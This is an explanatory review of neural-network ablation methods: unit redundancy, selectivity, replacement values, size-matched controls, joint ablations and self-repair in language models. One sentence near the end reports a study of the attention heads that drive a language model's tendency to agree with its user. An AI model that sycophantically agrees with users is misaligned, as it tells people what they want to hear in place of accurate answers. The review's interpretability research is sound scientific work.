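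The same reasoning gives a minimum average error rate when a randomly chosen unit fails. This minimum rises with v̄/n, the degree of vulnerability divided by the number of units, so high vulnerability guarantees damage even if an engineer retrains the readout after each ablation.

Low vulnerability does not guarantee that a frozen readout will still work after a unit is removed, as the COPY system with the higher threshold showed. Removing either copy also loses no information when the weights are 6 and −4, so the minimum is zero and all the damage comes from the later weights. Retraining could restore the output exactly by setting the surviving copy's weight to 2.

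This gap between the minimum and the actual damage is likely to matter most in wide layers. Gutknecht and colleagues also analysed a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of faces, with up to 2,048 activations in a layer. The degree of vulnerability of its convolutional layers was zero up to numerical error. Because the measure is zero for every unit in these layers, it cannot be used to rank them, and any damage from ablating one of them would have to come from the readout.

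### Selective units and damage to single classes

So far, "harmless" has meant that some overall score stays about the same. In 2018, two groups of researchers reached apparently opposite conclusions about single units, largely because they used different scores.

The question was whether a unit that responds mainly to one class is especially important to the network. Researchers had found many such units and often took them as a guide to how networks work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured a unit's class selectivity as

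selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average activation for all other classes. A unit with an average of 0.9 for lions and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. One that is active only for lions has a selectivity of 1, and one that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0.

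Morcos and colleagues then silenced units one at a time and measured the increase in the network's loss on test images. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095, and silencing a highly selective unit often had little effect. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so silencing less selective units tended to increase the loss more. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results. They concluded that selective units may be unnecessary or even harmful, and that studying them to understand a network may be misleading.

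Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied with the same kind of experiment, but they also recorded the drop in accuracy for each class and took the largest drop as a measure of the unit's importance. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responds to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

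Both results can be right because a drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel even that. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit did not cause a larger drop in overall accuracy, though it did cause a larger drop in the class affected most.

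The largest of 365 drops in accuracy is always partly due to chance, especially with 200 test images per class. But chance would not explain why the classes that got worse were related to what the units responded to. Removing the waterfall unit also hurt recognition of fountains and hot springs, whereas the classes that improved after an ablation were not related in this way to the unit removed.

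As in the small digit network, an average can hide a unit that matters for one class. Without the bed unit, accuracy on bedrooms dropped by 15 points but did not fall to zero, so the network could still recognise many bedrooms from other evidence.

Counting how many of the network's answers change is a stricter test than measuring accuracy. If an ablation corrects five answers and spoils five others, accuracy stays the same even though ten answers have changed. Casper and colleagues counted changed answers because they wanted to know whether a smaller network could compute the same function, which equal accuracy does not establish.

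Later experiments helped to explain why a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the effect of removing it. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by how selective they were for a class and how active they were overall. They then silenced one group at a time in four image networks. Silencing the group that was both the most selective and the most active did the most damage to recognition of its class, while silencing many other selective groups did little. Looking at selectivity alone averages these two kinds of unit together. Linear probes could also identify classes from groups whose removal had almost no effect, so being able to read information from a group was again a poor guide to whether the network used it.

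Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training objective that discouraged selectivity in all units at once, partly because redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

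This shows that networks can learn these tasks well without selective units. It does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose networks had learned selective units and depended on them for some classes, because a network can come to rely on selective units even if it could have been trained to do without them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly supports the finding that damage can be specific, and extends it beyond image classifiers with a few hundred units in a layer. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected an audio model's classification of music by genre, whereas silencing randomly chosen neurons had no effect. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a larger effect from suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces. The model's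 ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects remained largely intact.

Both experiments silenced many units at once, so they show that selective units matter as a group. Each unit might still be dispensable on its own, as in the group that handles "an".

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) comes closer to a single-unit test. The model solves Sudoku puzzles, and some neurons in its final layer each correspond to filling in a particular cell. The experiment used 1,000 positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit, so either was a correct next move. It took the cell the model was about to fill and fixed the corresponding neuron or neurons at their average activation, which lowered the probability of that move by 0.59. The model's raw score for the other cell's digit hardly changed, so most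 of the probability went to the other move. Because both moves were correct, a test that accepted either would probably have shown little drop in accuracy, even though the ablation had changed what the model did.

Shilov and colleagues found that groups of neurons within a single language model differ greatly in how much they depend on one member. Besides the six neurons for "an", they tested a group that helps the model copy a name from earlier in a text. They again silenced most other neurons in the relevant layers, and removing one neuron from this group raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Because those other neurons were silenced, the test could not show whether they would have made up for the loss in the intact model.

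## What replaces the removed activity

A researcher who ablates a unit in a trained network has to replace its activation with some number, because the next layer's sums still include that input. The result can depend on which number the researcher chooses. Zero is an input to the next layer like any other activation. If a unit's activation stayed between 3 and 5 during training, the next layer never received a zero from it, so setting it to zero can hurt the network's performance even when other units hold all of the unit's information.

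### Five kinds of replacement

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0 for every input.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average activation over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation gives the unit, on each input, the activation it has on another input chosen at random.
- Counterfactual ablation takes the activation from an edited version of the same input, in which only the fact under study is different.
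- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least damage.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the first three replacements can differ. Half the pictures contain a lion. Units 1 and 2 are exact copies, each with an activation of 5 when there is a lion and 3 when there isn't. The readout adds the two activations and outputs "lion" when the sum exceeds 7.5. Suppose we ablate unit 1.

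| Replacement for unit 1 | Sum with a lion | Sum without a lion | Accuracy | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 10 | 6 | 100% | – |
| Zero | 5 | 3 | 50% | 50 points |
| Mean, which is 4 | 9 | 7 | 100% | 0 points |
| Resample, 3 or 5 equally often | 8 or 10 | 6 or 8 | 75% | 25 points |

Unit 2 holds all the information about lions in every row, so unit 1 is completely redundant. Only mean ablation gives the effect of zero we want. Someone who used zero ablation would conclude that the network needs unit 1.

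### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the activation carried about the input. Spoofing, which accounts for all the damage in the table, is the effect of the new value itself. That value may make the later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or in a way they never processed any training input.

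Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all replace a unit's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input, so they all remove the same information, which for unit j is I(Xⱼ;Y | X₋ⱼ). When the score is log loss, any difference between their effects must come from the mismatch term in Gutknecht and colleagues' equation, which measures how poorly the frozen readout handles the new value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation also removes the average. The average is the same for every input and so carries no information about the input, but later layers may still depend on it.

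Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as any constant can, and no random replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average. In the lion example, resampling inserts 3 half the time and 5 half the time. Always inserting 3 loses no points and always inserting 5 loses 50, so resampling loses 25 on average. Such an average can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Here any constant above 2.5 and up to 4.5 is harmless. In a real network the researcher has to search for the constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, starts from the mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 training steps.

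Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, a language model, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They ablated attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation had 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation. So for a typical component, about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from setting the output to zero rather than from losing the information it carried.

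Even the best constant can leave some mismatch. In the earlier example of two copies with outgoing weights of 6 and −4, replacing the first copy with a constant c makes the output 6c − 4u, which is lower for lions than for other pictures whatever c is.

Counterfactual ablation takes its replacement activation from an edited version of the input, so the replacement does depend on the input. For a sentence about Mary and John, the edit might change only the two names. The new activation then fits the rest of the sentence, which reduces spoofing, but someone has to construct the pairs of inputs, and that is difficult for less regular tasks. If the edit reverses the right answer, the new activation also supplies evidence for the wrong one. In the lion example, the two copies would contradict each other, so their sum would be 8 for every picture and the network would always report a lion.

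Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, measured how much the choice of replacement value can affect the result. They found the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that mattered most for one task, then replaced those neurons' activations while the model did another task of the same kind. On formal reasoning, accuracy fell by 32.9 points with counterfactual values, 8.0 with the mean and 6.2 with zero. On language tasks, the drops were 19.6, 6.2 and 8.5. All three methods supported the study's conclusion that each kind of task has largely its own neurons, but the measured size of the effect varied greatly between methods.

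### Which values are unfamiliar

The clearest case of damage from an unfamiliar value comes from image networks that process a picture as a set of vectors, called tokens. Most tokens correspond to a patch of the image, but some networks also have a few "register" tokens, which correspond to no patch and give the network extra room for calculation. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced all four registers of the network DINOv3 after every block. Replacing them with zeros reduced the accuracy of a linear probe on photographs in 1,000 classes from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% or 62.1% when they instead used the registers' average values, random noise with the same mean and variance, or the registers from other photographs.

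The network therefore needed plausible values in the registers, but for this task it didn't need the information they held about the particular photograph. Mean ablation was strong enough to detect a loss. When Parodi and colleagues applied it to the token that summarises the whole image, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance.

*Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) reports that, in four models that answer questions about images, setting the image's activations to zero once and letting later blocks compute new ones did more damage than setting them to zero again after every block. Repeated zeroing removes more information, so lost information cannot explain why it did less damage. No other replacement tested produced a comparably large gap.

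However, a unit's mean activity can be a more unusual value for it than zero. Morcos and colleagues ablated growing numbers of feature maps in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that setting them to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

A likely explanation is that the units in these networks output zero whenever their total input is negative, so zero may be a very common activation. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on nine pictures in ten and 10 on the tenth. Its mean activation is 1, a value it never takes. Zero ablation changes the unit's activation on only one picture in ten, while mean ablation changes it on all of them, adding a small activation on the nine where the unit would have output 0. With hundreds of units ablated, these small activations could add up.

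In language models, replacing activity with zero and replacing it with its mean often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that silencing five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems by 40.6 points when their outputs were set to zero and by 36.3 points when they were set to the mean. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated sets of components in five models and found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops under the two methods. For sets of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they selected the neurons.

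Replacing a unit's activation with zero may give similar results to replacing it with its average only because the two values are almost the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of 0.988 or more between the results of the two methods in five models whose average activations are very close to zero. In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

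The choice of replacement also matters more when the researcher replaces most of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test that keeps only a small set of components and replaces everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. Zeros also delete the contributions of components that counteracted the prediction, so the higher figure does not show that the chosen components were sufficient.

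### A control of the same size

Replacement values differ in how much they disturb the network as well as in how typical they are. If a unit's activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average squared change in activation is σ² under mean ablation, 2σ² under resampling and σ² + μ² under zero ablation. For unit 1 in the lion example, these are 1, 2 and 17. A large enough disturbance might do damage whatever its source, so a researcher needs to know how much damage an unrelated disturbance of the same size would do in the same place.

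Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ran this comparison on whole blocks of image classifiers. MambaVision has two kinds of block for moving information around the image. Attention blocks let each part of the image take information directly from the others, while Mamba blocks scan the parts in order and update a summary as they go. Every block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later blocks read. The output has many channels, and each channel holds one number for each part of the image.

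Kousar and Zia used all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They followed these steps for each block:

1. Replace the block's output x with its average x̄ over 256 reference images, one average per channel. This adds the disturbance Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream.
2. Restore the block and add a shuffled version of Δ instead, with the same numbers assigned to different channels. A disturbance of (3, 0, −4) might become (−4, 3, 0). Its overall size is still 5, and it enters at the same place, but it no longer matches what the block computed.
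3. Repeat the second step with ten different shuffles and average the damage.
4. Subtract the damage from the shuffled disturbances from the damage in the first step. The difference is the content effect, C.

The test covered three sizes of MambaVision (T, S and B) and two networks that have attention but no Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. In the table, damage and content effects are in percentage points of accuracy.

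| Network | Average damage per block | Largest C, ignoring sign | Blocks where ablation was significantly worse | Blocks where the control was significantly worse | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.33 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0.24 |
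| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, ablation and the control did almost the same damage. Averaged over the 12 blocks, C was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Removing the block with the largest ablation effect did 1.13 points of damage, so it would rank as the most important block in an ordinary ablation study. But the shuffled disturbances did 1.29 points of damage there. The large effect therefore reflects a large disturbance at a sensitive place and gives little information about what the block computes.

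Results from the other two networks show that the test can detect content. Ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the control in DeiT-Small, and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. But in the first layer of DeiT-Small, the control did far more damage than ablation, 10.1 points against 1.4. Shuffling can put large values into channels whose values are normally small, so a control of the right size can still produce unusual activity.

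Kousar and Zia checked for this in MambaVision with a second control, which keeps each number in its channel but reverses the sign of about half of them. This control gave nearly the same average result. Resampling ranked the blocks in almost the same order as mean ablation but tended to do more damage, as expected from its larger disturbance.

They also point out that MambaVision's blocks do little damage to begin with. A block that costs 0.1 points can't have a content effect of a whole point, so a small C is partly a consequence of small damage. The last column of the table corrects for this. It is the typical size of C divided by the typical damage d:

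content share = √(ΣC² / Σd²)

after a correction for sampling noise. On this scale MambaVision is comparable to Swin-T, and only DeiT-Small stands out. The figure for MambaVision-B is too noisy to distinguish from zero. What sets MambaVision apart is mainly that it tolerates the loss of any one block, and not that its blocks' content matters unusually little for the damage they do.

### Joint removals and corrupted images

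When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks from MambaVision-T at once, performance fell by 20.58 points, compared with a total of 2.96 points when they removed each block separately and added up the drops. Across the three model sizes and both kinds of block, the effect of removing all the blocks of one kind together was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single effects. This pattern can arise when components compensate for one another's loss.

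Several disturbances that point the same way also add up to a larger one, regardless of their content. Kousar and Zia therefore used a group control that applied the same shuffle to every block in a stage of the network, which kept aligned disturbances aligned. The control's joint effect was only 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of its single effects, so size and alignment do not explain the result for whole groups. They do explain most of it for pairs, since only one of the four pairs of attention blocks with the strongest joint effects did significantly more damage than its control.

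Kousar and Zia also tested MambaVision-T on 10,000 images with each of four corruptions. Of the 12 blocks, ablation and control differed significantly in four under JPEG compression, four under random noise, five under blur and none under altered contrast. Under noise, removing the first Mamba block did 4.1 points more damage than its control, but removing the first attention block did 4.0 points less. On clean images these differences were only about 0.1 and 0.2 points, so a control measured on clean images cannot replace one measured on noisy images.

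The replacement values may have contributed to these differences, because they were averages from clean images. In a separate test with larger images, mean C was +0.23 points when Kousar and Zia recalculated the averages at the new size, and almost exactly zero when they reused the old ones. Unsuitable averages can hide a content effect.

### From blocks to single units

The control keeps the block's own output and adds the shuffled disturbance to it, so most of the information in the output remains. If the ablation does clearly more damage than the control, the damage depends on the direction of the disturbance and not only on its size and location. That is evidence that the content mattered, though the later layers might simply be more sensitive in that direction. If the two do equal damage, the ablation effect is not evidence that the network needed the block's content, but it doesn't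 show that the content was redundant or unused either. For example, the attention blocks of MambaVision-T had small content effects when removed one at a time, but removing all six did 12.8 points more damage than the aligned control.

The same reasoning applies to a single unit, but the procedure has to change because a unit has only one activation, which leaves no channels to shuffle. Ablating the unit changes the summed input to each unit in the next layer by the change in its activation times the weight connecting the two. A researcher could compute these changes with the weights shuffled among the next layer's units, then restore the ablated unit and add the shuffled changes to the summed inputs. The shuffled changes would have the same overall size as those from ablation and enter at the same place. For a feature map, the researcher would have to use the same shuffle at every position.

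Li and Subramani compared each set of components with a random set of the same number and type. This controls for how many components are removed, but not for how much their removal disturbs the network. Two units can differ greatly in how active they are and how large their outgoing weights are, so removing one may disturb the next layer far more than removing the other.

Kousar and Zia removed whole blocks from networks in which the residual stream carries everything else past the removed block, so their figures do not apply to single units. In a small network without such a bypass, like the digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer, all information must pass through the layer that contains the ablated unit. In a very wide layer, changing one unit may disturb the network so little that neither the ablation nor its control measurably affects accuracy.

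## Removing several units together, and compensation by later layers

Ablating single units often can't distinguish copies from unused units, but ablating several at once can. If the readout needs only one of two copies, the network fails when both are removed, but removing two unused units doesn't affect it. If there are three such copies, removing any two does no harm, so the redundancy can be detected only by removing all three.

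### Choosing which units to remove

Researchers rarely know in advance which units to remove together, and large layers have too many possible groups to test them all, so researchers have to test a selection. A layer of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups. The 20 units in the first hidden layer of the digit network form about a million groups, which is few enough to test, but a layer of 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

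One option is random cumulative ablation:

1. Put the layer's units in a random order.
2. Ablate the first unit and test the network, then ablate the second as well and test again, and so on until no unit is left.
3. Plot the score against the share of units ablated.
4. Repeat with other random orders and average the curves.

The area under the average curve summarizes the result in one number. If the score runs from 1 for the intact network to 0 when every unit is removed, the area is close to 1 for a layer whose score stays high until almost all units are gone, and close to 0 for a layer whose score collapses after the first few removals. Morcos and colleagues used such curves to compare networks trained in different ways. Unused units dilute the mean single-unit effect but hardly change this area. The curve can't show which units compensate for each other, and its right-hand end, where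 few units are still working, depends heavily on the replacement value.

Another option is to test every pair, of which a layer of 300 units has 44,850. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two ablation effects and Δ₁₂ is the joint effect, the interaction between the units is

I₁₂ = Δ₁₂ − Δ₁ − Δ₂

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard extension of this formula to larger groups, which subtracts from each joint effect everything that smaller groups already explain. When any one of three copies is enough, all single effects and pairwise interactions are 0, and the three-way interaction is 1. Testing every pair would therefore miss this redundancy.

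Researchers can also choose a group because other evidence suggests that its members work together. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five models that answer questions about images, using pictures such as one of a blue strawberry. They selected cases in which a model answered "blue" when asked about the strawberry in the picture and "red" when asked what colour strawberries usually are. They first copied activity between the two runs to find the attention heads that pushed the answer one way or the other, which were 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads. They then silenced these heads one at a time and all together, to see whether the effect lay in single heads or in the group. Removing the group that promoted the expected answer changed "red" to "blue" in 68 to 96% of cases, but changed the answer about the strawberry in the picture in only 0.8 to 7.5%.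 The question about the picture serves as a control, since the removal would have affected both answers if it had simply broken the model.

Gong and colleagues start from a group of components already known to matter. They remove it, measure every other component's ablation effect again, and rank the components by how much their effects have grown. This takes only about two runs per candidate. They tested the method on GPT-2-small, using a group of three heads that help the model name the person who receives something. Earlier research had identified eight other heads as backups for these three. The method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-unit ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method no longer found the backups.

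### Three cases with two units

If a network scores 1 when intact and 0 when units A and B are both removed, at least three simple arrangements could explain this joint effect. The units could be backups for each other, so that either one is enough for full performance. They could contribute equally, so that each adds half of the score. Or they could be in series, so that the network needs both, for example because B computes its activity from A's.

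| Arrangement | Effect of A | Effect of B | Joint effect | Joint effect ÷ sum | Joint effect − sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined | +1 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Series | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Random cumulative ablation also separates these cases. If A and B are backups for each other among many unused units, the network keeps working until both are removed, which on average happens two thirds of the way through. The area under the curve is therefore about 2/3, compared with 1/2 for equal shares and 1/3 for units in series. With k backups, it is k/(k + 1). A single indispensable unit also gives 1/2, so the area alone can't distinguish it from equal shares. The individual curves look quite different, though, because with one indispensable unit each curve falls from 1 to 0 in a single step.

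Subtracting B's effect from the joint effect gives the damage that removing A does once B is gone. For backups, A's effect rises from 0 to 1 when B is missing, and for units in series it falls from 1 to 0. If the joint effect is larger than the sum of the individual effects, each unit matters more when the other is gone, as we would expect of units that can stand in for each other.

Information theory agrees, at least for an ideal readout. Suppose that A and B are the only sources of information about the answer, and divide that information into the redundant, unique and synergistic parts R, U₁, U₂ and S. Removing A loses U₁ + S, removing B loses U₂ + S, and removing both loses everything. So

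joint loss − sum of single losses = (R + U₁ + U₂ + S) − (U₁ + U₂ + 2S) = R − S

If removing several units together causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, redundancy exceeds synergy. If the joint loss is smaller than the sum, synergy exceeds redundancy. The rule reverses when the quantity measured is the information that units supply, rather than the loss from removing them. For example, two copies of a one-bit answer supply 1 bit each but only 1 bit together, so a joint total below the sum indicates redundancy.

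Real readouts are not ideal, so neither rule is reliable. Suppose A and B are exact copies, each with an activation of 1 for a lion and 0 otherwise, and the readout adds them. If it reports a lion when the sum exceeds 0.5, the shares of lions lost by removing A, B and both are 0, 0 and 1, as for backups. If the threshold is 1.5, the shares are 1, 1 and 1, as for units in series. If the score is instead half the sum, removing them lowers it by 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A and B are fully redundant in all three cases, and the results differ only because the readout or the score has changed.

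Two units can look like backups for each other even when neither carries any information. Suppose A and B both have an activation of 1 for every picture, and the total for a lion exceeds the readout's threshold by 1.5. Setting either unit to zero does no harm, but setting both to zero makes the network miss every lion. Mean ablation would show no effect, because each unit's mean activation is already 1.

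### Conflicting interpretations of joint effects

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from joint effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, took a joint effect below the sum as evidence of redundancy. The study concerns Geneformer, a network that learned from the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov removed features (directions in a layer's activity, which a second network had picked out) instead of single units. The effect d of a removal is the change in some feature of a late layer, measured in standard deviations. For three features, the ratio is

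R_ABC = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples, and 94.1% of 5,000 measured effects were below the sum. Kendiukhov concluded that redundancy increases as more features are involved.

Other explanations fit the results at least as well. Each triple took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features could feed the later ones. Features in a perfect series would give ratios of 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triples, so the ratio would also fall as more features were removed. The formula also ignores the signs of the effects. If one removal changes a late feature by +1 and another changes it by −0.5, and the effects simply add, the ratio is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, without any redundancy or interaction.

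Two of Kendiukhov's own results also count against redundancy as the explanation. One triple combined features from different biological pathways, which should have less information in common, yet its ratio was 0.56, slightly lower than the average for triples from a single pathway. Also, removing the third feature after the other two usually changed very little, whereas if the features backed each other up, removing the last one should do the most damage. The experiment does show that the features' effects overlap or partly cancel.

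Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a network that sorts jets, which are sprays of particles from a collider, by whether a top quark produced them. They removed all 15 pairs of six important attention heads and measured damage as the fall in the network's log-odds for a top quark. When removing a pair did less damage than the sum of the two heads' separate effects, they interpreted this as redundancy, reasoning that one head partly compensates when the other is gone. But such compensation would make the single effects small and the joint effect larger than their sum.

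The pairs with the strongest apparent redundancy also look suspicious. Removing the most important head, L0H1, caused damage of 1.51, and removing its neighbour L0H2 caused damage of 0.73. Removing both caused damage of only 0.732, less than removing L0H1 alone. In all four pairs of heads from the same layer, removing both did the same damage, to within rounding, as removing only the less important head. We would expect this if the second removal in a layer had cancelled the first, so that only one head was off. Until someone rules that out, the joint measurements for these four pairs are unreliable.

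The pairs that combine L0H1 with a head in a later layer don't have this problem, and their joint damage was 84 to 86% of the sum. However, Rai and Ganguly's other measurements show that L0H1 strongly influences the output of all four later heads, so the heads are at least partly in series.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, drew the opposite conclusion, interpreting a joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects as redundancy. Ye trained ten small networks, each with four layers of four attention heads, to sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists, counting an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. Some components had small ablation effects despite having large gradients, which meant that small changes to their weights would affect the loss considerably. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage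 points on average, while removing all of them from a network together lowered it by 43.8 points.

Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure is the joint drop divided by the average single drop, not by the sum of the single drops. If the effects simply added up, this ratio would equal the number of heads removed. By Ye's counts, the ten networks had 35 such heads in total, or an average of 3.5 each. If the joint test removed about that many, the single drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop would still be much larger, at about four times that sum.

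Results also varied widely between networks. In one, the average single effect was −0.5 points, and the joint removal took accuracy from 73% to zero. In another, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was only 14, less than the sum of the single drops, which would be at least 18 for two or more components. Ye had also selected the components partly for their small single effects, which makes a joint drop larger than the sum more likely. Still, redundancy is a more plausible explanation here than for Geneformer, because 21 of the 35 heads were in the second layer, and heads in the same layer can't be in series. A control with aligned disturbances of the same size, like the one Kousar and Zia used for groups of blocks in MambaVision, would strengthen the case.

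In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied heads involved in a language model's tendency to agree with its user. They call one pair synergistic because removing both heads did much more damage than removing either alone, and other pairs redundant because removing the second head added little damage. Ye would probably have called the first pair redundant. Comparing the joint effect with each single effect instead of their sum can't show whether a pair is synergistic or redundant, because two units that contribute equally also do more damage together than either does alone.

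A ratio therefore can't show redundancy without other evidence. The researcher also has to know whether one component feeds another, the signs of the single effects, and how much damage a disturbance of the same size causes. It also matters whether the score has reached its floor, since removing a second component can't do further damage to a network that already performs at chance. The most direct evidence of redundancy is that either unit alone can restore the behaviour, as with the neurons for "an", provided that each also carries the information by itself.

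### Self-repair in language models

In the examples so far, the later layers simply received less input after an ablation. In large language models, later components often offset the loss by changing their own output, although their weights stay the same. Researchers call this self-repair and measure it by comparing two effects.

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The logit is a sum of contributions from all the components that write to the residual stream, rescaled at the end. A component's direct effect on a word's logit is its own contribution to that sum. The effect of ablating the component also includes any resulting changes in what later components contribute.

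McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the damage from ablating a layer with the loss of that layer's direct effect. They used a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct effect alone would have done. They had expected it to do at least as much, because later layers would also lose the ablated layer's output. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, the direct effect of the heads in layer 20 grew. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

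They also found that late feed-forward blocks tend to lower the logit of the leading word, and lower it less when the heads that support that word are removed. At the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that silences random units during training, so self-repair doesn't depend on training with missing units.

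Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads in several models, on ordinary text. In the terms used here, their measure is

self-repair = direct effect lost − fall in the logit

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair in every model studied.

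Some of it needs no other component to take over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number σ that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, which scales up everything that is left. If d is the lost direct effect and σ′ the new divisor, then with no other change

new logit = (σ/σ′) × (old logit − d)

With an old logit of 15, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio σ/σ′ of 1.02, the new logit is 14.79. It falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The choice of replacement value also affects the ratio. For one head that showed the effect clearly, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the tested words with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and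 100% with zero ablation.

Self-repair can also occur when later neurons stop counteracting the ablated head, as McGrath and colleagues had seen in feed-forward blocks. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, their net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The head's direct effect was x, so the 0.7x difference counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, though the neuron varied from text to text.

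They also suggest, more tentatively, that many heads can do the same job. On this view, the first head to detect that a task needs doing does it and leaves a signal that it is done, and if that head is missing, a later one does the task. The backup heads in GPT-2-small give this idea some support, since they also copy names on other texts, where they are not filling in for anything. However, Rushing and Nanda had the impression that nothing compensates for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that simply look up the previous word.

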